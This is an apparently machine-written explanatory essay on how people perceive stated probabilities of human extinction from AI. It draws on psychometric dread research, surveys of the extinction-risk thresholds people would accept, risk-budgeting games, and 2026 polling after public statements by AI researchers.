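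For the low figure, the choice is mainly between "1 percent" and "1 in 100". Some people seem to treat 1 percent as the bottom of the scale, and "1 in 100" may be harder to dismiss because it mentions a case in which the disaster happens. For the high figure, "1 in 5" probably sounds worse than "20 percent", but the best evidence comes from the slider experiment, whose results are least reliable at 20 percent.

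All these results concern illnesses, side effects and small sums of money. A simple experiment could test the effect for AI. Half the participants would read that experts put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at "10 percent", and the other half would read "1 in 10". Everyone would then rate how likely it seems, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". If the effect is about as large as Sirota and Juanchich found for perceived probability (0.36), about 120 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

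### Choosing a format

No format is neutral. A campaigner who wants people to worry about AI can truthfully describe a risk as "1 in 10", while a company that wants to reassure them can just as truthfully call the same risk "10 percent". Sirota and Juanchich accept that the 1-in-X format may be useful for persuading people to avoid a risk, but they advise against using it to inform them.

A writer who wants to inform should normally use percentages. Larger percentages always mean larger risks, differences are easy to see, and nobody has to imagine a group of people or futures. Percentages can also express any estimate, including 15 percent, which falls between 1 in 7 and 1 in 6. Their main disadvantage is that they may sound too mild, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. The COVID-19 researchers therefore recommend giving mainly percentages but adding the expected number of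 deaths per 10,000 people, which makes the risk seem higher. For extinction, a writer could do the same with "10 percent, or 1 in 10" without saying what the 10 are, though readers might remember only the more alarming "1 in 10".

Pictures solve the problem less reliably. In the Down syndrome experiment, a grid of icons made the two ratios seem equally likely. In the lottery experiments, a similar picture removed the clear difference in ratings, but people who only had to choose still avoided the lottery more when they saw one losing ticket out of 20. For AI, the writer would also have to explain what each icon stands for.

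Whichever format writers choose, they should use it for every figure in the article, including comparisons with other dangers, and state the period each figure covers. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is easier to follow as "10 to 20 percent" than as "1 in 10 to 1 in 5", which seems to run backwards.

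## Which hazards do people dread, and is AI one of them?

How much people fear a disaster depends on its kind as well as its probability. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) point out in *What makes risk acceptable* that car crashes kill and injure far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Psychologists study such differences with the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on the same scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. If people rate AI much as they rate nuclear power, a stated 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI should worry them more than a 10 percent chance from something familiar.

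### Rating 30 hazards

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food coloring, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's risk of death, giving the least risky item a 10 and an item twice as risky a 20. Others rated the benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

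Participants also rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill and care can prevent death, and whether the risk is new. They also covered whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

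Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The order of the 30 items was much the same as in 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit.

Several of the nine scales overlap. In 2013, for example, the more people dreaded an item, the more likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, with a correlation of 0.75. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace the scales with a few factors, each a weighted combination of all nine. Researchers choose the weights so that the first factor captures as much of the variation between items as possible, and the next does the same for the variation that is left.

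Two factors were enough to summarize the ratings in both years. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. In 2013 the loadings on dread risk were strongest for dread itself (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and catastrophic potential (0.85). The average of the nine squared loadings on dread risk is the share of the variation it captures, 37 percent. Unknown risk captured another 47 percent.

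The two factors were less clearly separated in 1978, when the dread scale had similar loadings on both (0.67 and 0.60). Together they explained 80 percent of the variation in 1978 and 84 percent in 2013, but dread's share rose from 21 to 37 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have made dread more important, while growing knowledge may have reduced the importance of the unknown factor. They warn that neither study had enough participants for a proper statistical comparison.

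### Why nuclear power stood out

*Rating the Risks* compares the League's answers with those of students, members of a business and service club, and experts on risk. The League and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it much lower. The experts' risk scores closely matched the estimated yearly deaths from each item, but the lay groups' scores matched them only moderately.

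Lay people seem to have been thinking about how bad a nuclear accident could be. When asked to suppose that the next year would be disastrous, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in any year. That estimate left out later deaths, which may explain part of the difference. Because respondents were asked to assume a disastrous year, we can't tell from their answers how likely they thought one was.

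People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar, less dreadful and less likely to kill. The contrast was still there in 2013.

| Average rating in 2013 (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Commercial flights | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
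| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Old and familiar | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Risk score (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 34 | 50 | 20 |

Commercial flights had the second-highest dread risk of all 30 items, but their risk score was slightly below the average of 35. Participants probably knew that airliners rarely crash. If so, people can dread a hazard and still take its low probability into account. A listener who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI has no such low probability to reassure them.

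In 2013, an item's risk score rose with its dread score but, surprisingly, fell with its score on unknown risk. This may be because the least understood items on the list were things like food coloring and contraceptives, which seldom kill anyone. Nuclear power was extreme on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it had fallen to tenth on unknown risk. We can therefore learn little from the data about a hazard that is both poorly understood and deadly, which is how many people would describe a dangerous AI.

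### From dread to regulation

Slovic reviewed a decade of this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). He reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation to achieve that.

The 2013 replication gives less support to this link. In 1978, people tended to want larger safety improvements for items with higher risk scores. The correlation was 0.75 among those who had judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had judged risks. In 2013, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19. With just 30 items, the margin of error around 0.25 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the link may have weakened without disappearing.

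People can rate a hazard as very risky without wanting it to be much safer. Handguns had the highest risk score in 2013, at 77, but on average participants considered their current risk about acceptable. The same people wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer and motor vehicles at least 4.7 times safer. Many Americans who think handguns are deadly still oppose restricting them. People who dread AI could likewise oppose regulating it, especially if they distrust the government more than the AI companies.

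Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2014) argues that Americans' priorities for government action mainly reflect which victims they think deserve protection and where they think the government should intervene. He doubts that misjudging the size of risks explains these priorities. On this view, people might demand action on AI, whether or not they dread it, because a few companies are imposing a danger on everyone else.

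### Averages and individuals

The high percentages from factor analysis describe average ratings, which leave out most of the disagreement between people. Suppose that differences between hazards explain a fifth of the variation in individual ratings of dread and of risk, and personal quirks explain the rest. Suppose also that the hazards' true average ratings for dread and risk have a correlation of 0.9. Across individual ratings, the correlation would be only 0.18, so dread would explain about 3 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Across averages of 75 people, dread would explain about 73 percent, because the quirks would mostly cancel out.

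Averages across people are useful for predicting which hazards a society will worry about most, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person who dreads AI will also consider it risky. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge this problem and note that other researchers have built models that account for differences between individuals.

In a related criticism, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that dread and novelty explain much less of individuals' risk perception than the averages suggest, and that the usual scales omit an important predictor: whether people think a technology interferes with nature. Someone who considers it wrong to build an artificial mind might find AI threatening for that reason, and none of the nine scales would measure that belief.

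Culture and social group also affect how people see hazards. The business and service club ranked nuclear power only eighth on the same questionnaire that the League and the students filled in. A map of hazards from one country may not apply in another. Researchers have used the method in Norway, Hungary and Korea, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) applies it to views of AI in Germany and China.

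### Liking a technology

People who expect a technology to be useful tend to consider it safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across fields, citing a 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic. Many useful things are dangerous, so the pattern needs an explanation.

Slovic and his colleagues proposed the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it. If they like it, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this by telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. After reading that nuclear power had large benefits, for example, people tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. In another experiment,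 time pressure strengthened the link between judging benefits high and judging risks low, as one would expect if people rely more on feelings when they have less time to analyze.

Neither the 1978 study nor its replication found a significant relationship between risk and benefit across the 30 items. But different participants scored the risks and the benefits, so the results couldn't show whether a person who liked an item also thought it was safe.

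The affect heuristic predicts that people who enjoy using a chatbot will think extinction by AI less likely than people who dislike it, even if both groups are told the chance is 10 percent. The experience account of the description-experience gap makes a similar prediction, because frequent users have seen many harmless days with AI. The two accounts differ about people who use AI constantly at work but resent it. The affect heuristic predicts that they will be worried, while the experience account predicts that they will be calm, because their experience has been just as harmless. The affect heuristic also predicts that an advertisement describing only AI's benefits will make extinction seem less likely, even to someone who never uses the product.

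### AI on the map

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey covered seven digital hazards: generative AI, malware, phishing, identity theft, the theft of passwords and other credentials, internet browsing, and sharing information on social media. Participants rated each hazard on nine scales similar to those from 1978, and separately said how risky it was.

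Generative AI was the only one of the seven hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Most of the others scored high on dread but were well understood. Yet participants rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky overall. For every hazard, ratings of overall risk rose with dread but had little to do with unknown risk, so being unfamiliar apparently did little to make AI seem risky.

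The comparison was also biased in AI's favor. Malware and identity theft are harmful by definition, while the questionnaire described generative AI as a tool that creates text, images and videos, and gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which applies the psychometric approach to tasks that AI might do, notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Because the list omitted nuclear power and pandemics, a high dread score for AI shows only that it scored high among digital hazards.

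Carbone and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups. People in the first group strongly dreaded digital hazards but thought they understood them. Those in the second were mostly unconcerned, those in the third found the hazards both dreadful and mysterious, and those in the fourth were moderately worried but did the least to protect themselves. The groups overlapped heavily, so they are better read as tendencies than as types of people. Their average score was 0.10 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means groups that run into one another.

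Most participants thought they were less at risk from digital threats than others of the same age and expertise. This optimism can keep someone from worrying about phishing, since a careful person may really avoid it. But it offers no comfort about human extinction, which would kill everyone, however careful they were.

Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11* found that 49.2 percent of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing workers, compared with 52.3 percent for biological warfare and 17.7 percent for flying. The question about AI concerned only jobs, so the answers don't show how much people fear that AI will cause human extinction.

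Differences in wording may explain why the figure for flying is low when its dread rating in 2013 was high. Chapman's participants reported their own fear, while participants using the psychometric scale rated whether "people have great dread" of a hazard. Many people who are calm on a plane know that others are terrified. Someone could likewise rate AI as widely dreaded without being afraid of it themselves.

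### Two different hazards called AI

Today's chatbots and a future AI that nobody can control would sit far apart on the map. People choose to open a chatbot, can close it at any time and are used to its harmless mistakes. The risk from a system that could cause extinction would be involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and new. Its ratings on the psychometric scales would be similar to those of nuclear power in 1978, or worse.

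The Italian ratings therefore don't measure how people feel about extinction from AI, but they do suggest that reactions to the 10 percent figure could depend on the kind of system people picture. Someone who pictures a chatbot will feel little dread and may find the figure absurd, while someone who pictures an uncontrollable machine has good reason to dread it. Many articles about the risk don't specify the kind of system.

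People can probably distinguish AI's existential risk from its current harms when someone explains the difference. In research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich, people who read warnings about the existential risk remained aware of the current harms.

Familiarity could eventually reduce dread of AI, as it seems to have reduced the mystery of nuclear power, but it hasn't done so quickly. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans' views of AI science didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. Their strongest concern was unintended consequences, and people can still worry about where the technology is heading after they become comfortable with a product.

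### The same 10 percent from different hazards

If dread matters apart from probability, it should raise concern whether the risk is 1, 10 or 20 percent. Probability neglect is a separate effect, in which people's reactions change little as the percentage changes. The simplest comparison for AI is a danger that people choose, such as climbing Everest. Climbers accept a risk of death of perhaps a few percent, and few people want to ban the climb. In 2013, mountain climbing scored 1.6 out of 7 for involuntariness and 5.2 for controllability. An equal chance of dying because of someone else's AI system should cause much more concern and more demand for regulation.

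Extinction from AI or an asteroid would kill everyone, so both hazards would be at the top of the scales for catastrophe and fatality. An ordinary person can't avoid either one by skill or care, and exposure to an asteroid is involuntary. The psychometric scales therefore predict only a small difference between a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI and the same chance from an asteroid, due mainly to AI being newer. Friedman's argument allows for a much larger difference in what people want the government to do, because companies are building AI and could stop, while nobody is to blame for an asteroid.

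The classic psychometric studies can't test these predictions, because participants rated the hazards without any stated probabilities. A hazard could seem riskier because people dreaded it or because they thought it more likely to kill them. Some experiments held the probability constant, though at levels far below the AI figures. In Sandman's comparison of nuclear waste and radon, people found the waste much more threatening at the same risk. In Sunstein's arsenic experiment, a gruesome description of the cancer raised the average payment by 87 percent when the risk was 1 in 1 million and by 24 percent when it was 1 in 100,000. Only 83 students took part, so the decline from 87 to 24 percent may be due to chance. If it is real, dread may add proportionally less to a 10 percent risk than to a tiny one.

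To test directly whether people dread AI more than other hazards, researchers could tell every participant that experts put the chance of human extinction within a century at 10 percent, and vary only the cause: AI, an asteroid or an engineered virus. Participants would then say how likely they think extinction from that cause is, how much it worries them and how strictly the government should act. The question about likelihood is essential because someone who dreads AI may believe the 10 percent figure for AI but not for an asteroid, and would then be reacting to a higher perceived probability.

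## How large a chance of extinction do people say they would accept or act on?

People may dread a disaster but have more urgent things to spend money on, so researchers have also asked how large a risk of extinction people would tolerate. In one survey, the typical American said the chance would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction should be society's top priority. In another, half the Australians refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe from AI in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. These answers seem to conflict, because a 10 percent chance would be too small for the typical American to put first but well above what half the Australians would accept.

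### The 30 percent threshold

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. In the first, 185 Americans typed their own answers to two questions, with no suggested probabilities: how likely human extinction was in the next 100 years, from 0 to 100 percent, and how likely it would have to be this century for preventing it to be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

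Among Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, and the median threshold for making its prevention the top priority was 30 percent. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent, though neither differed significantly from the American answers. Most people in both countries set a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that they don't think extinction is likely enough yet to be the top priority.

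Many of the Americans contradicted this when asked a simpler question. Sixty-three percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, but 71 percent had set a threshold above their own estimate, so at least a third of the sample must have done both.

In a later study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 2.3 for ranks picked at random, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. The bidders in McClelland's insurance experiment split similarly over a 1 percent risk.

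People's answers seem to depend heavily on what they compare extinction risk with. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether work to reduce extinction risk was more or less important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care. On average, participants rated it more important, at 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were comparing it with the rest of government as a whole, and they also answered questions about how bad extinction would be and whether they had a duty to prevent it. Those who ranked eight separate issues had to decide whether extinction risk mattered more than health care in particular.

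### Why is the threshold so high?

One possible reason is scope insensitivity, which *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes as a failure to value things in proportion to their size. A 10 percent chance of losing a city of one million people means 100,000 deaths on average, and so does a 1 in 80,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people on Earth. If only the number of deaths mattered, someone who thinks a 10 percent chance of losing the city should be society's top priority should think the same of a 1 in 80,000 chance of extinction.

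People have trouble evaluating extinction by itself, as they do a single percentage, because they have nothing to compare it with. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues therefore asked some participants to consider a smaller disaster first. These participants gave a threshold for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, then one for a risk that would kill everyone in the world. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among those who hadn't considered the city.

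Another experiment tested whether people set high thresholds because they don't know how to weigh an unlikely disaster. Some of its 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute course on multiplying the chance of an event by the harm it would do. In one example, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, so an eruption was worth preparing for. Most of those who took the course got at least two of the three practice problems right, but their threshold for extinction hardly changed.

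| Group | Median threshold | Set a threshold above their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 | 30 percent | 71 percent |
| China, February 2023 | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| US, January 2023 | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| US, January 2023, after the city question | 9.5 percent | 63 percent |
| US, March 2023 | 22 percent | 61 percent |
| US, March 2023, after the course | 20 percent | 77 percent |

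The course lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction. The median was 5 percent among those who took it and 12 percent among those who didn't. Perhaps the practice problems had accustomed them to small probabilities. The course was meant to make people take unlikely disasters more seriously, but it led more of them to think extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

Suppose people believed a stated figure for AI and compared it with their own threshold. A 1 percent chance would meet the threshold of fewer than half the people in every group. A 10 percent chance would meet it for at least half of those who had considered the city, but not for half of any other group. A 20 percent chance would also meet it for at least half of two more American groups and just under half of another. Going from 10 to 20 percent would then matter more than the flat weighting curves suggest.

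However, people don't seem to use their thresholds in this way. After the city question, participants rated how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and each of five other issues, from −3 (strongly prefer the other issue) to 3 (strongly prefer extinction risks). They averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 for those who hadn't considered the city, a difference that could be due to chance. Although the city question had halved the threshold, it barely changed priorities. Participants may have lowered their extinction threshold just to be consistent, because giving the same threshold for a city and for the whole world would look odd.

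Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. That may be too strong, because the averages differed between the two experiments by much more than either intervention changed them. People who hadn't considered the city gave slightly more priority to extinction in January (0.54), while those who hadn't taken the course gave more priority to the other issues in March (−0.68). The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, whereas the March participants had first estimated how likely extinction was. The order and wording of the questions may therefore influence priorities more than a lesson in arithmetic.

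### Is extinction worse than losing most of humanity?

People might also set high thresholds because they don't think extinction is much worse than other enormous disasters. Schubert and colleagues tested this in a set of studies with 2,507 participants, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

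The first difference is four times as large as the second if only deaths matter, but the second is larger if humanity's future matters more, because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild. Parfit thought the second difference was greater but expected most people to choose the first, and most did. Only 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans chose the second.

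Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version added a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died.

| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
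|---|---|---|
| People die | 23 percent | 19 percent |
| Zebras die | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| People become sterile | 47 percent | 29 percent |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| Promise of a wonderful future | 77 percent | 67 percent |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The results for zebras and the reminder support this, though the American result for sterilization was not quite statistically significant. The reminder was also close to a leading prompt, since it included the statement that extinction would leave "no future for humanity". Even so, among those who read it, half the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first difference was greater.

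The majority view isn't necessarily a mistake, because philosophers disagree about whether it is a moral harm that future people would never be born. Schubert and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that reflection may lead people to that view, but careful thinkers could also have different values from other people. Of 28 people who had made reducing the risk of extinction their most important cause, 24 thought extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

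People who count only deaths would be about equally concerned by a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 12.5 percent chance of losing 80 percent of humanity, since both come to 800 million deaths on average. It would matter little to them whether an estimate of AI risk refers to extinction or to a catastrophe that some people would survive, but a campaigner who thinks extinction is uniquely bad would consider that distinction essential. They could both understand a 10 percent chance of extinction correctly and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

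### What Australians would give up

In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), 933 Australians weighed stated risks from AI against stated benefits. According to Noetel, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support a 50-year delay for the same reduction. Half wouldn't accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

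Support for a delay doesn't show how much people would sacrifice, because many may not want advanced AI. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Someone who expects little good from the technology gives up nothing by waiting ten years and might even welcome the delay.

The offer of longer life is a harder test because nearly everyone would want it. If a person has 40 years left and the catastrophe would kill everyone immediately, accepting the gamble gives a 99 percent chance of 60 years, or 59.4 years on average, compared with 40 for refusing. Even if losses count double and a 1 percent chance has a decision weight of 0.04, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated for money, the danger would offset only about 3 of the 20 extra years. With the weight of 0.54 from Suter and colleagues' curve for side effects, it would offset all 20, and the person would refuse.

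Probability neglect could therefore explain the refusals, but other explanations are also plausible. Some respondents may have cared about their grandchildren or humanity's future, which the calculation leaves out. Others may have doubted that AI companies would deliver the benefits, or thought it wrong to gamble with the lives of people who hadn't agreed to it.

If half refused the gamble's 1 percent risk, the other half presumably accepted it or weren't sure. At least 44 percent of respondents must then have demanded that AI be as safe as flying without refusing a risk about 300,000 times that of a single flight. They may have considered aviation the right standard for ordinary products but made an exception for an extraordinary reward. They may also not have known clearly how safe flying is, and taken "as safe as aviation" to mean "very safe".

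Noetel's article doesn't define a catastrophe or quote the questions. The dangers it mentions include biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which could kill millions without ending humanity. Respondents may have imagined a disaster on that scale rather than extinction, so the 1 percent result may not be a limit on the extinction risk they would accept.

### Can someone hold both views?

A homeowner might refuse a new kitchen if it came with a 1 percent chance of the house burning down. The same person probably wouldn't make fire safety the largest item in the household budget unless the risk were far higher, because they also have to pay for food, the mortgage and their children's education. These choices are consistent, because refusing the gamble only requires thinking the kitchen isn't worth the risk, while making fire safety the top priority requires thinking it matters more than any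 other use of the money.

The Americans who gave a median threshold of 30 percent were ranking priorities and considering extinction from any cause, whereas the Australians were deciding whether to consent to a gamble that risked catastrophe from AI. More people agree with a statement that commits them to less. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports other results from SARA, including that about 8 in 10 Australians agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree without ranking AI above health care, or even above pandemics.

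People may also object more to a danger somebody adds than to one they already face. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment by Perfors and Van Dam in which people chose between two lotteries. People tended to avoid the riskier lottery when only that one could wipe out their winnings, even if it was the better choice, but they tended to prefer it when both lotteries could, even if it was the worse choice. The Australians who considered the 1 percent gamble could avoid that risk by saying no. Someone who thinks humanity is likely to destroy itself anyway might be more willing to gamble on AI, particularly if AI could reduce the other dangers.

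All these answers were hypothetical. Respondents could support a ten-year delay without bearing its consequences, or set a threshold of 30 percent without giving up hospital funding to pay for extinction prevention. They may also have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number they have just seen. The Australians had to consider chances the researchers had chosen, and 1 percent may have sounded large after a question about reducing a risk to 0.5 percent, if that question came first. The Americans saw no such figure, but people tend to choose round numbers like 20 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. When Karger's team had the public answer as "1 in X" after reading about rare events, estimates of AI extinction risk were far lower, and the same method might lower thresholds too.

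Neither set of results shows whether support would change with the stated probability. Coleman and colleagues didn't state one, and Noetel reports support only for reducing the risk from 5 to 0.5 percent. The 80 percent who backed the delay might also have backed it for a reduction from 1 to 0.1 percent, which would avert only a fifth as much risk. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups different starting figures.

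### Dividing a budget between extinction risks

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) did vary the probabilities, though its participants were also spending imaginary money. The 2,072 Americans played the director of an organization with $100 million to divide between three independent extinction risks. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that chance. Their goal was to maximize the chance that none of the three happened.

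Since humanity has to survive every risk, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If it has a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the 40 percent to 80 would increase that to 3.2 percent. Raising the 4 percent to 9 would increase it more, to 3.6 percent, even though a gain of 5 percentage points sounds much less impressive than a gain of 40. Other things being equal, money therefore does the most good when it is spent on protecting against the most likely disaster.

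Participants rightly spent more on risks that money could reduce more. But they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the most likely disasters. Describing the same problems in terms of survival didn't help. Showing the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk didn't help either. In that version, 59 percent of participants failed a question that checked whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest offering decision-makers a choice of complete budgets, each labeled with how much it would reduce the total risk.

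Multiplying survival chances matters less for risks the size of the AI figures. If AI has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction and an asteroid has a 1 percent chance, humanity has a 79.2 percent chance of surviving both. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would raise that chance by 0.99 points, and cutting the asteroid risk by one point would raise it by 0.80. In the example with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent, a one-point improvement against the likelier disaster raises the chance of surviving both ten times as much as the same improvement against the other. For AI, dividing money evenly when one risk is much cheaper to reduce than another would be a more serious mistake than ignoring the multiplication.

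### Games with real losses

Maier and colleagues designed a game in which 157 people could lose real money. In each of 100 rounds, players chose between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe one had a 50 percent chance of paying 1 penny. The risky one had a 47.5 percent chance of paying 10 pence and a 5 percent chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. Players who went extinct kept their earlier winnings in one version of the game and lost them in the other.

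Players who keep their winnings earn an average of 4.75 pence from a risky choice and 0.5 pence from a safe one, but each risky choice also carries a 5 percent chance of losing all future earnings. The extra 4.25 pence is 5 percent of 85 pence, so the risk is worth taking only when the remaining rounds are worth less than 85 pence. For someone who plays well, that happens when 44 rounds are left. The best plan is therefore to make 56 safe choices and then 44 risky ones, even though only about one in ten players who follow it will avoid extinction.

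Players took more risks towards the end, as they should, but were far from following this plan. By round 50, they were choosing the risky lottery about 47 percent of the time, when they should still have been playing safe. Overall, though, Maier and colleagues found that players in this version were too cautious.

Players who could lose everything did much better. Their best strategy was to take risks early, when they had little to lose, and become more careful as their winnings grew. They came very close to it, and by round 50 they chose the risky lottery only about 10 percent of the time. This version may also be the better model of human extinction, because Coleman's participants gave the destruction of all human progress as one of their main reasons for considering extinction bad.

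The chance of extinction in that game was always 5 percent. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a 100-round game in which the chance was 2.5, 5 or 10 percent. Players who went extinct lost all past and future earnings. In any round, a player could pay 2 pence to halve the risk, another 2 pence to halve it again, and so on.

Suppose a player has £2 at stake, counting both past winnings and likely future ones. When the risk is 10 percent, the first 2 pence cut it to 5 percent and save 10 pence on average. The second payment saves 5 pence and the third saves 2.5, but a fourth would save only 1.25 pence, less than it costs. The player should therefore spend 6 pence, which leaves a risk of 1.25 percent. The player should spend 4 pence on a 5 percent risk and 2 pence on a 2.5 percent risk, which also leaves 1.25 percent.

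Someone who spent 4 pence every time would spend too much on the smallest risk and too little on the largest. Real players also spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, much as prospect theory's flattened weighting curve would predict. They went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

These players risked a bonus rather than their lives and endangered nobody else. But like Tversky and Kahneman's students, they could trust the stated chances and compare several of them, and they knew exactly what protection cost. They still spent too little against a 10 percent risk relative to what they spent against a 2.5 percent one, so people who hear a single disputed figure for the risk from AI will probably adjust even less to its size.

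## How has the public reacted to the AI figures so far?

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly supported Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he said. He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

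A post's view count includes repeat views and people who scroll past, so it doesn't show how many people took in the message. It is even less clear how many saw the 10 percent figure. Axios attributes that figure to Hubinger, so someone could have read Coxon's post, or a headline about it, without seeing a percentage.

Other news followed within days. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, while President Trump played down the danger. People who answered a poll that month could have been reacting to any of this, not just to a stated probability.

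### What the pollsters asked

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points.

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17 percent |
| Significant | 20 percent |
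| Moderate | 26 percent |
| Small | 15 percent |
| None | 7 percent |
| No answer | 15 percent |

The figures for a small risk and no risk come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They fit the 22 percent Landymore gives for people who saw a very small risk or none. This question measured how large people thought the risk was, not how afraid they felt, although Landymore's headline calls most Americans "terrified".

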